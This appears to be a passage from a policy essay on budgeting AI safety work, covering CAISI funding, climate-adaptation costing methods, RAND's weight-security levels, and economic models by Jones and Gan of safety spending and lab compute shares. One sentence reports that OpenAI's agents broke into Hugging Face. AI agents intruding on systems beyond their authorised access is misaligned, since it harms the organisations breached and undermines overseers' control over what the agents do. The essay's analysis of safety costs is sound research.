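Adding capability to the costing would be fairly simple. Suppose, as an invented example, that monitoring progress and running tests takes three times as much staff time in a fast scenario, because there are more models and each takes longer to examine. The cost of that workstream would rise from $13.7 million to $41.1 million. With IFP's percentages for overhead, contracts and compute added, the equipped centre would cost about $120 million a year rather than $84 million.

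Compute could change the total even more. IFP's $5.7 million for compute comes to about $31,000 a year for each of the 185 posts. If CAISI's 149 technical staff used AI agents as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher, at about $600,000 a year each, the agents would cost $89 million, more than the entire equipped centre. CAISI may never need that much, and developers might give it free access to their models. But the 8% share for compute is based on an assumption about how people will do technical work, and their methods are changing quickly.

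IFP also assumes that tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", so CAISI can hire most of its engineers early and later move them to other work, such as running the tests. METR had to enlarge its own tasks within a year, which suggests that this assumption is optimistic, at least for tests of how much a model can do. The assumption matters because developing tests and standards is the largest of the four workstreams, at 47% of their cost. If CAISI planned to move half of these staff to running tests after two years, but still needed them to replace old tests, it would have to hire others for $12.3 million a year, or $16 million with overhead, contracts and compute.

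Neither costing shows how long it would take to fill the posts. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that recruiting for government was difficult and that finding experts in testing AI, who could easily earn more elsewhere, was harder still. The Associated Press reported that by November the centre had lost staff, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Even with an $84 million appropriation, it wouldn't become IFP's equipped centre within the year.

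### What Congress has done with the request

Congress has not yet decided on funding for fiscal 2027, which runs from October 2026 to September 2027. For fiscal 2026, it provided at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at NIST and up to $10 million for work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. The administration then requested a large increase for fiscal 2027. IFP puts the request at $27 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, shows CAISI's funding rising from $11 million to $28 million.

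A request like this has to cover about 580 days, from the end of February 2026, before the spring models, to the end of the 2027 fiscal year. Over that time, the METR time horizon would grow about eightfold if it doubled every 196 days, and about ninetyfold if it doubled every 89 days.

The House draft of the bill that funds NIST is dated 24 April 2026, so the House had little time to react to the new models. Gates and Szakal's summary of the draft lists $725 million for NIST's laboratory programmes, down from $844 million in 2026, with no separate amount for CAISI. The administration had asked for only $729 million for the laboratories, so its increase for CAISI would also have come out of a shrinking total. IFP suggests that NIST's leaders could move money to CAISI on their own authority if Congress doesn't act. That would be hard, because raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84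 million would take about a tenth of what the House proposes for all the laboratories.

The Senate's appropriators published their draft on 12 November. It is more generous to science in general, and *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) describes its increases for the National Science Foundation and for NASA's research as modest. But by late November the House had passed only three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Akin.

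A stopgap law keeps agencies at roughly their 2026 funding until 11 December. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office is preparing for another stopgap until 31 March, with exceptions for programmes that need more than last year's funding. The exceptions Akin mentions include NASA's Moon programme, missile defence and submarines, but not CAISI. If Congress agrees, CAISI could be funded at a rate of about $10 million a year for the first half of fiscal 2027, well under half of what IFP thinks even a limited centre needs.

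Congress is also considering a separate bill to establish CAISI permanently in law. The House science committee approved it in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). FedScoop says the bill provides $20 million a year, but an authorisation of this kind normally sets what Congress may spend, and a spending bill must still supply the money. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that neither this bill nor the others in its package had reached the House floor, although a combined version might get a vote in December.

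The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks $20 million is too little. In committee he proposed raising it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying it wasn't possible to know exactly what CAISI would need. The senior Democrat on the committee, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the amendment. A month later, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Obernolte told a hearing that the amount would end up "closer to $100 million a year". He could have defended a figure without knowing the exact need by estimating costs for slow and fast progress, giving each a rough probability, and telling the committee how likely $20 million was to be enough.

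## Costing the work sector by sector

To cost work by sector, a planner divides it into parts, asks people who know each part to estimate its cost, and adds up the estimates. IFP did this on a small scale when it priced CAISI's four workstreams separately. The method suits AI safety because few people know what all of the work costs. Someone who builds secure server rooms can price one, but probably doesn't know what it costs to test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology.

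A developer would normally divide the work by kind, such as testing, security, monitoring and alignment research. A government worried about AI-enabled attacks might instead divide it by the parts of the economy that need protection, such as banks, hospitals and the power grid. The developer pays to stop a dangerous model from misbehaving or reaching people who would misuse it, and the government has a separate budget for limiting the damage if that fails.

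Adding up separate estimates for each sector can count shared work more than once and miss work that no sector covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government asks what it would cost to protect power companies, banks and hospitals from hackers who use AI. Three groups of experts, one for each sector, estimate $500 million, $700 million and $900 million, for a total of $2.1 billion. But each estimate includes $300 million for finding and repairing flaws in the same widely used software. The government has to pay for that only once, so the real cost is $1.5 billion. The total would also leave out the water supply if no group considered it its job, and nobody would notice the omission by checking each estimate separately.

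### The UN's estimate for climate adaptation

Climate adaptation has the longest record of costing by sector. Adaptation means reducing the harm from a warmer climate, for example by building higher sea walls, rather than cutting emissions. As with AI, planners must spend much of the money before they know how much harm is coming.

*Investment and Financial Flows to Address Climate Change*, published in 2007 by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), estimated how much more the world would have to spend in 2030 because of climate change, beyond what growing populations and economies would need anyway. The table shows the results in billions of dollars a year, as they appear in a review, *Assessing the costs of adaptation to climate change* (Parry, Arnell and colleagues, 2009).

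| Sector | World | Developing countries only |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture, forestry and fisheries | 14 | 7 |
| Water supply | 11 | 9 |
| Human health | 5 | 5 |
| Coastal zones | 11 | 4 |
| Infrastructure | 8–130 | 2–41 |
| Total | 49–171 | 27–66 |

Infrastructure accounts for all of the difference between $49 billion and $171 billion. The other four sectors each have a single figure, but those figures aren't necessarily more certain. For health, Parry and colleagues report that the estimates behind the $5 billion figure range from $4 billion to $12 billion.

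The secretariat based its infrastructure figure on the average annual damage from weather disasters between 1951 and 2005. This was $21.1 billion for the great disasters recorded by the insurer Munich Re, and $87.7 billion after the secretariat scaled it up to include smaller ones. It divided both sums by the world's investment in buildings, roads and other physical assets in 1978, the middle of the period, and took the results, 0.7% and 2.9%, as low and high estimates of the share of investment vulnerable to climate change. (Parry and colleagues print the second share as 2.7%, but only 2.9% leads to the published total.) With $22.3 trillion of investment expected in 2030, between $153 billion and $650 billion would be vulnerable. The secretariat assumed that protection would add 5% to 20% to the cost of the vulnerable assets, which gives $8 billion to $130 billion.

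The top of that range is 16 times the bottom. The choice of which disasters to count accounts for a factor of about four, and the assumed mark-up accounts for another factor of four. The UNFCCC text attributes the range partly to the climate scenario, but none of the steps uses temperature, so the estimate would have been the same for any amount of warming. The range reflects how little anyone knew about the cost of protecting a building.

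The sector estimates were also based on different futures. The water and coastal estimates used one pair of emissions scenarios, the health estimate used an older pair, and the agriculture and infrastructure estimates started from a projection of the world economy. The secretariat assumed that water planners would build for the climate of 2050 and coastal planners for that of 2080, and that both knew exactly what that climate would be. It defended the mix of scenarios on the grounds that they hardly differ by 2030, although it accepted that they do differ for water and coasts. This defence is reasonable for the climate, which changes slowly, but it would be a poor one for AI, where METR's fast and slow trends differ widely after only a year. Adding a security estimate based on the fast trend to a hospital estimate based on the slow one would not give the cost of preparing for either trend.

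A UNFCCC factsheet from the time calls the secretariat's results "indicative only" and describes them as broad contours. Negotiators still used them as a basis for discussing how much money poorer countries needed.

### What Parry and colleagues found missing

Parry and colleagues, a group of climate researchers in Britain, concluded that the real cost was probably two to three times the estimate for the sectors it covered. The estimate also left out energy, mining, manufacturing, retail, finance and tourism. The secretariat had considered ecosystems but excluded them from the total because the evidence was too thin. Parry and colleagues thought that protecting ecosystems could cost another $65 billion to $300 billion a year, the upper end of which is more than the total for the five included sectors.

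They declined to publish a new total because they thought it needed a much larger study, but their corrections give a rough idea of the scale. Doubling the original low estimate of $49 billion a year and tripling the high estimate of $171 billion gives a range of $98 billion to $513 billion. Including ecosystems raises the range to $163 billion to $813 billion, which barely overlaps with the original.

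Some of the gaps within sectors were simple omissions. The health estimate covered diarrhoea, malaria and malnutrition in low- and middle-income countries. These make up only 30–50% of the extra disease that the researchers expected there, and the estimate excluded rich countries. The water estimate left out floods and assumed that a country could move water freely from its wet regions to its dry ones, which is unrealistic for a large country.

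For infrastructure, the secretariat applied its mark-up to the investment it expected, which in many poor countries is far too low even for today's weather. Adding 10% to the cost of a drainage system does nothing for a town that has no drains. Parry and colleagues call this shortfall the adaptation deficit. They estimate that removing it from housing and infrastructure in low- and middle-income countries would cost about $315 billion a year for 20 years. Adapting the improved infrastructure to climate change would then cost an extra $16 billion to $63 billion a year, compared with the secretariat's estimate of $2 billion to $41 billion. The new range is 5% to 20% of $315 billion, which is the secretariat's mark-up applied to a larger base.

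Comparing the sectors also exposed assumptions that looked harmless on their own. The estimate implied that adapting to climate change would cost one-fortieth as much as feeding a larger population in agriculture, while the corresponding ratio in water was one-third. There may be a good reason for such a large difference, but the secretariat didn't give one. This check takes almost no effort, and it is one of the better arguments for costing by sector, since a single overall figure would have hidden the discrepancy.

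Comparing an estimate with others is a weak test if they share a method. Several earlier studies of developing countries had produced figures of a similar size, from $4 billion to $109 billion a year, and some people took this as confirmation. Parry and colleagues disagreed, because most of the studies had borrowed the same mark-up method from a 2006 World Bank report. The few detailed local plans that existed tended to give higher figures. For example, flood agencies in England and Wales expected climate change to cost them an extra $30 million a year in 2011 and $720 million by 2035.

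More fundamentally, the secretariat never stated how much of the damage its spending would prevent. Parry and colleagues expected the first tenth of the damage to be disproportionately cheap to avoid, and some of the rest to be impossible to avoid. A sector estimate therefore needs a target. "The cost of protecting agriculture" could mean the cost of preventing 10% of the losses or 80%, and if two groups of experts assume different targets, their figures can't sensibly be added.

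### Crossing sectors with scenarios

The World Bank's *Economics of Adaptation to Climate Change* (2010) fixed one of these problems by using the same futures for every sector. It estimated each sector's costs under two climate models, one wetter and one drier. The results form a table with a row for each sector and a column for each scenario. Unlike the 2007 total, the sum of each column is the cost of a single possible future.

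The World Bank (2011) puts the cost for developing countries at $70 billion to $100 billion a year between 2010 and 2050. Even the low end exceeds the UN secretariat's earlier estimate of $27 billion to $66 billion for those countries. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it supports the view that the earlier estimate was too low. The new range is also narrower, partly because both scenarios assume a world about 2°C warmer by 2050 and so don't cover faster or slower warming.

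The grid also shows where a change of scenario matters. According to PreventionWeb's *World Bank*, which covers an earlier release of the results, the drier future would be cheaper in every region except South Asia. A planner who cut every region's budget by the same percentage for that future would have left South Asia short. AI budgets could easily have similar exceptions. For instance, if models became much better at finding software flaws but no better at biology, banks would need more protection, while the cost of screening orders for dangerous DNA would not change.

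GSDRC's *The Economics of Adaptation to Climate Change*, a summary of the study, recommends that countries deal with uncertainty by starting with the weather risks they already face. It warns against rushing into long-term investments unless they suit a wide range of climates or the uncertainty has narrowed. Starting with existing risks also makes sense for AI, since hackers are already attacking hospitals. The warning against rushing is harder to follow, because some AI security measures take years to prepare and the danger may arrive before the uncertainty narrows.

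### Five levels of security

Planners have defined AI security, particularly the protection of model weights, more carefully than any other kind of safety work. In 2024 the research organisation RAND set out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker than the last.

| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who look for easy targets |
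| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking organisations |
| 5 | The same organisations when the target is a top priority for them |

An average technology company with widely available security products is at about level 1. To work out what the higher levels require, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It scored each method from 1 to 5 for how feasible it would be for each kind of attacker, then assigned the defence against each method to the lowest level whose attackers could use that method. Only states could use eight of the 38 methods, so defences against those eight are required only at level 4 or 5.

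This gives the planner the target that was missing from the climate estimate. Two contractors who both price level 3 are pricing protection against the same attackers, so the planner can compare their figures. The planner can also see what each further level costs. The first levels may be cheap for a large developer. In later work that applies the levels to research secrets, RAND notes that the measures for the lower levels are close to industry best practice, which most leading developers might already follow. Most of the uncertain spending is therefore likely to be at the highest levels.

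The levels also have limits as a basis for a budget. The 2024 study covers only the theft of weights. A company at level 5 could still have a model that sabotages the company's research, or customers who misuse the model through their ordinary access. The feasibility scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about the most capable attackers, whose abilities determine what levels 4 and 5 must include.

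### What the highest level would cost

There is only one published figure for the cost of reaching level 5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who also worked on the RAND study, proposes a US government programme lasting two to three years. It divides the work into hardware, software, personnel, facilities and shared services such as mock attacks by intelligence agencies. Building full-scale secure data centres, which is only part of the work on facilities, would take "tens of billions in funding". The proposal doesn't break this sum down or give a price for the other four areas.

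It's also unclear how much of the money would be for security. A data centre of that size contains billions of dollars' worth of chips that someone would want to buy anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary data centre costs $20 billion and a level 5 version costs $26 billion. If a developer needs a new data centre and chooses the secure version, the safety tax is $6 billion. If the government builds it as an extra facility, idle until an emergency, the cost of safety is the full $26 billion. Nevo's plan is for government-owned facilities with private partners, so its safety cost could fall anywhere between these two cases.

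The full sum would not be due at once. Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot centres that can run models but not train them, and only then full-scale construction. The pilots would test the technology and could also house, in an emergency, a model found to be dangerous after training. The secure facility in the CAISI+ memo is a better guide to the cost of the pilot stage than the full sum of tens of billions. The estimate there is $155 million to $275 million for the whole set-up of the centre.

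Level 5 security would also make a developer's work slower and less flexible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard written on behalf of a task force that includes security staff from the big laboratories. It is meant to stop attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. A developer would cut its research network off from the internet and hold the most valuable weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, where only approved and signed code can run. Staff would screen all outside data before it came in, and nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone.

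The enclaves would also physically limit how much data can leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the connection can carry at most 1 gigabyte a day. A thief who had beaten every other defence would still need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to get the weights out. But the limit applies to the developer too. Training one model across several sites requires constantly exchanging large amounts of data, and under the draft standard anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible, and mention couriers carrying data between sites once a day as a speculative alternative. For a company that had planned to spread its training over several data centres, the limit could cost more than the walls and guards, and a builder's quote wouldn't include that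 cost.

Other parts of level 5 have no price because nobody knows how to do them. The draft requires screening outside data for hidden attacks on the model, but it treats reliable detection as an unsolved research problem. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. A planner can budget for research on these problems, but not for the finished measures.

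RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic about a narrower task, building a level 5 facility for inference only, not training. The design strictly separates the parts of the system, uses one-way data devices, and relies on mathematical proofs that the most important components behave as intended. RAND says that such centres can be built today with proven technology. The drawbacks are limited outside connections, software that is hard to change, and tight restrictions on who can enter, so RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. RAND's summary doesn't give a price, a construction time or an estimate of the performance loss.

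Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of the most advanced models and defend them against the most capable states. The RAND design is consistent with this because it gives up some use of the models in order to defend them. It also leaves the weights exposed during training, so a developer would need another way to protect them for that period.

When the work starts also affects its price. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it to a finished data centre, and that some features can't be added later. Thiergart and colleagues make a similar point about chips, whose security features take years to develop. They aim to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could switch to it within six months of deciding to. That would require paying for buildings and chip designs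 well before anyone knew whether they were necessary.

A developer that tried to add up the cost of all its safety work today would also have no natural figure for alignment research, because nobody knows how much of it would be enough. Even with good prices for monitoring and testing, the total would be only a minimum, because some items would be missing.

### Protecting the rest of the economy

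Costings for the wider economy are at an earlier stage. *Securing the Stack* (2026), by the Washington think tank American Security Project, calls for at least $2 billion in extra spending on cyber and physical defences for American AI data centres by 2030. It supports the figure only with a footnote citing Encor Advisors' guide to data-centre prices, and it shows no calculation. A reader therefore can't tell how many data centres the money would cover, what it would buy for each, or how much is for running costs.

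The American Security Project also describes many threats besides attacks by AI or with its help, including dishonest employees, Chinese hackers who hide in American utilities, hurricanes, and the Iranian drones that struck three Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March 2026. Defences against these would help protect AI data centres and the services that depend on AI. That is not the same as protecting society from dangerous AI, so only part of the $2 billion would count as safety work as defined here.

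The $2 billion figure is much smaller than Nevo's. It would set up between 7 and 12 of the centres in the CAISI+ memo, or pay for perhaps a tenth of a full-scale level 5 programme, if "tens of billions" means at least twenty. The two estimates need not conflict, because they are for different levels of protection. The American Security Project wants minimum federal standards for the whole industry, while Nevo wants a few facilities that could withstand a determined foreign state. Quoting either estimate as "the cost of securing AI data centres" would leave out the level of protection, which is the most important detail.

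Sector boundaries also complicate costing here, because a data centre's protection depends partly on spending in the water sector. Data centres need water for cooling, and even one with excellent defences can go down if its supply stops. The American Security Project describes the utilities that supply this water as mostly small, with few IT staff and outdated control systems. Hackers linked to China spent ten months inside one Massachusetts utility that provides both power and water. The think tank recommends a permanent body to coordinate the agencies responsible for water, energy and communications, but it gives no separate cost estimate for securing the utilities.

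It also doesn't estimate the cost of defending banks or the power grid, or of defending against biological attack. Its much larger figure, $500 billion by 2030, is for more computing capacity. Nevo's proposal covers only AI systems themselves.

A sector-by-sector costing could borrow from climate adaptation, for which the UN secretariat described four methods. Planners can cost every measure in every place, which is the most accurate method but usually takes too long. They can cost a sample and extrapolate, as Oxfam did from 13 national plans. They can take current spending and add a percentage. Or they can model the threat and apply standard prices to the defences needed. For banks, which already spend a lot on security and know how much, adding a percentage might give a tolerable first estimate. For biosecurity, a model would probably work better, since the cost depends on things like how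 many people need masks and how quickly.

Adding a percentage to what water utilities now spend would repeat the mistake that Parry and colleagues found in the infrastructure estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small utility spends $20,000 a year on computer security and needs $200,000 to be reasonably safe from today's hackers. A planner who decides that AI makes attacks 20% harder to stop and adds 20% to current spending gives the utility $4,000, which would make no noticeable difference. If the planner instead adds 20% to the $200,000 the utility needs, the extra cost of AI is $40,000, but someone also has to find the $180,000 the utility already lacks.

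Whether that $180,000 belongs in an AI safety budget is a matter of convention. The utility should have spent it anyway, and it would also protect against ordinary criminals. The UN secretariat faced the same problem with water conservation and healthier coral reefs, which are worth having even if the climate doesn't change, and it counted only the extra cost of climate change. That approach is right for estimating how much harm AI adds. But a funder who pays the $40,000 and assumes that someone else will pay the rest may end up with a utility that is still easy to break into.

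## Deriving the budget from the value of the risk removed

A planner who can't work out what alignment research will cost can still estimate what its results would be worth. As an invented example, suppose a research programme would lower the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and people would pay $100 billion for that reduction. The government should then fund the programme at any price below $100 billion, so it doesn't need an exact costing to decide.

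### The price of a small risk

American agencies already put a price on small risks of death when they decide, for instance, whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They value a "statistical life" at about $10 million, meaning that if 100,000 people each faced a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would each pay about $100 to avoid it. Together they would pay about $10 million to prevent the one death expected among them.

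The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this price to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than American GDP per person (about $85,000). People can reasonably value avoiding that risk at more than a year's income because they could lose all their remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. If the catastrophe could come at any time in the next 20 years, the country could spread the payment over that period, at $5,000 a person each year, or about 6% of GDP.

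Jones counts only people who are alive today. He uses the 1% as a benchmark, not an estimate, and notes that the median answer in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general, without appealing to the distant future.

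The $10 million value of a life is open to question. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a discussion of Jones's paper, accepts his main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger. But according to Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, Chevalier also inferred a value of about $750,000 a life from what society spends on protection against asteroids. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $7,500 a person, or less than half a percent of GDP a year over 20 years. The asteroid figure is weak evidence of what people want, though, because governments may spend little on asteroids only because they neglect rare disasters, and Jones wants to correct that neglect.

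### Jones's model

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1% risk, which no budget may be able to do. Jones therefore builds a model in which a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. This goes on for a period of about ten years, at the end of which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The person should keep adding to the safety budget until the last dollar buys as much in improved survival as it would in consumption. That condition leads to the main equation:

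*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, *δ* is the risk, and *V* is the value of the rest of a person's life as a multiple of a year's consumption. *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

Jones uses numbers he considers low. With *η* at 0.01, doubling the budget would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. *V* is about 180, which is $10 million divided by the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. The resulting budget is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of GDP.

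For the full model, Jones replaces the fixed *η* with a curve. Part of the risk cannot be removed at any price, and each additional year's worth of GDP removes the same proportion of the removable risk that remains. In the central case, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. A full year's GDP would remove half of that removable portion, leaving a risk of 0.75%, and a second year's GDP would reduce it to 0.625%. Jones had no measurements of these proportions, so he chose values near the middle of the possible range and then varied them.

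| Assumptions | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

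More effective spending doesn't always justify a larger budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove a fifth of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend is 7.2%. That share rises to 15.8% if the same spending would remove half the removable risk, but falls to 12.5% if it would remove four-fifths, because a smaller budget then removes most of it.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of them, either because the risk was very low or because spending reduced it too little.

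### Checking the total over ten years

The central result doesn't fit the argument that Jones started from. A budget of 15.8% of GDP comes to about $13,400 a person each year, or $134,000 over the ten years. By that argument, removing the entire 1% risk is worth $100,000, and this budget would remove only a third of it, a reduction worth about $33,000.

The mismatch in the March 2025 version seems to come from the units. Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but compares the cost with a value of life measured in single years of consumption. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth 18 ten-year periods of consumption. Using 18 in the main equation lowers the result from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year.

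The correction matters even more for the full model. In the central case, each of the first dollars spent would buy about 41 cents' worth of safety, and later dollars would buy less, so the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero in more than a third of the random runs. But if the risk is 5%, the lower of the two survey medians, each of the first dollars buys about two dollars' worth of safety, and a large budget makes sense. The case for spending several percent of GDP therefore requires a risk above 1%, or more effective spending than Jones assumed.

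A result from computer security limits the budget even when nobody knows how effective the spending is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts how Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss from a breach on preventing it. The most spending is justified when protection works moderately well, because weak protection isn't worth buying much of and a little very effective protection is enough.

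On Jones's curve, too, justified spending never exceeds 37% of the preventable loss, however effective the spending is. If spending can remove half of a 1% risk, the preventable loss is $50,000 a person, so the limit is about $18,400 a person, or 2.2% of GDP a year for ten years. For a 5% risk, the limit is about 11% of GDP a year.

### Dividing a laboratory's compute

Jones calculates a sum for a whole country and doesn't discuss how an AI developer should use its chips. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models that choice for a single laboratory in the working paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. The lab can use its compute to serve customers, make its models more capable, or do safety research. At the start, 45% goes to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety. Gan assumed these shares, though Anthropic has estimated that about 6%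 of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026.

The model covers a takeoff period, which runs from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. With the starting shares, this period lasts 18 months. The lab's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share gives safety eight times as much compute at the end as at the beginning. Capability research speeds up as the lab's AI improves, because the AI does part of the research, but the pace depends only weakly on compute. Halving the share for capability research would lengthen the period by only about four months.

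Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which lowers the hazard. The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet, and here the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. It follows this formula:

hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger from another month of using models at a given capability, and *k* is the danger from each further step in capability. Speed is how fast the lab takes those steps. Both *h* and *k* rise as the models become more capable. Slowing down adds to the danger from use and doesn't reduce the total danger from the steps, but it gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. With the starting share of 5%, the lab learns enough to halve the hazard at any given capability about every eight months.

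Extra compute speeds up this learning only modestly. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab can learn by watching the models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% makes the lab learn about a fifth faster.

If the starting shares of compute never change, the probability of a catastrophe during the takeoff period is 75%. Gan then lets a regulator take compute from customers, as long as they lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period. If the lab uses this extra compute to hold safety at a constant 14.8% of all compute, the probability falls to 57.7%. If it uses more of the extra compute early, the probability falls to 51%. When the initial probability is 25% instead of 75%, early use lowers it to 14%. For both initial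 probabilities, the extra safety work under early use removes about half of the cumulative hazard.

The best plan that Gan found puts more than a third of compute into safety at first, then reduces the share in steps, returning to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Knowledge gained early is more valuable because it lowers the hazard in every later month, including the most dangerous ones near the end. Customers also lose less from giving up a tenth of the compute early on, when the lab has fewer chips and weaker models. In a simpler plan that works almost as well, the lab gives safety about 26% of compute until capability has risen three-tenths of the way, then returns to 5%. The probability of catastrophe under this plan is 52.1%.

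The advantage of spending early partly depends on the assumption that progress in safety research depends on its share of the lab's compute, not on the number of chips. Under this assumption, a tenth of the lab's compute produces as much progress in the first month as in the last, when a tenth is eight times as many chips. Safety research might also become much more productive when researchers can study stronger models, but Gan shows that even a tripling of productivity over the takeoff period would not reverse the advantage of spending early.

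Gan's 11.5% sacrifice is a policy choice rather than a figure derived from the value of a life. Jones's price would make a fall in risk of 24 percentage points worth $2.4 million a person, far more than most people could pay, because the price comes from decisions about small risks. Gan also calculates what larger sacrifices would achieve. The table is for a lab whose customers can use all the chips freed when capability research ends.

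| Loss of customer services | Catastrophe probability if only customers give up compute | If the lab may also cut capability research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% |

The first 11.5% lowers the probability by 24 points. Going from 11.5% to 69.1% lowers it by only 21 more points if customers provide all the compute. A regulator could use such a table to decide when further safety is no longer worth the loss.

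At larger budgets it helps to take compute from capability research as well, because customers' remaining chips become increasingly valuable. The same is true at small budgets if customers couldn't use the freed chips, since finishing the takeoff period sooner would then benefit them less. The choice also depends on how much the lab already spends on research. According to Anthropic's accounts, at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Gan concludes that a lab with that balance should slow its capability research rather than ration its customers further, but adds that the accounts don't show the exact research share.

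### Committing to a share in advance

A lab usually has to choose its shares before it knows how well safety research works. Gan tested 13 possibilities, which differ, for example, in how productive the research is and whether its results still apply to stronger models. In the ten where safety work doesn't also make models more capable, the lab can commit to a constant share and face a catastrophe probability at most 0.15 percentage points higher than if it had known which possibility was true and chosen the best constant share. This is because the lab can afford the same shares in all ten cases, and their ranking hardly changes.

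When safety work also advances capability, a lab that commits in advance can lose up to 5.9 points, even if customers can use all the freed chips. The lab reaches each level of capability sooner, which makes up for some of the services that customers lost. If it had known this, it could have done more safety work.

Gan compares constant shares only with other constant shares, so this is not a defence of fixed shares in general. The lab still faces a 57.7% probability of catastrophe, compared with 51% if it spent early. If the danger continues after the takeoff period, the constant share that Gan recommends for customer-funded safety still leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe.

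### Where Gan's numbers come from

The main risk figures come from an example by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who judged that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% risk, and that a strict safety regime could reduce the risk to 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be to achieve that reduction. Because Gan built the group's belief that safety research works into the model, the model can't show that it does.

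Gan acknowledges this and calls the results a conditional scenario. The paper also covers only one lab, represents its rivals by a 12-month limit on delays, and measures losses to customers on an invented scale rather than in dollars. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and reports checking all the output. The paper's reasons for spending early are more convincing than its percentages because they don't depend on the risk being 75% or 25%.

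### When to spend if the date is uncertain

Gan's lab knows when the takeoff period starts, but a funder who has to decide years earlier doesn't. Well before the current models existed, the Global Priorities Project proposed, in an abstract on the Future of Life Institute's website, to model the value of extra safety funding under uncertainty about when human-level AI would arrive. It expected direct safety work to be best if AI came soon, and theory and field-building to be more important if it came later.

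*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) sets out the main argument for acting early. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it tends to rise with the logarithm of the work done, so each extra year of work adds less than the one before. An extra year therefore makes more difference if AI comes soon, when people will have done little work, than if it comes late, when many others will have had time to contribute.

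Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, using median estimates from a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They thought early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. But they expected the late case to receive ten times as much work in total, and thought people in 2015 were 1.5 times better at seeing what the early case would need. Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so extra work on the early case was about three times as valuable as extra work on the late case.

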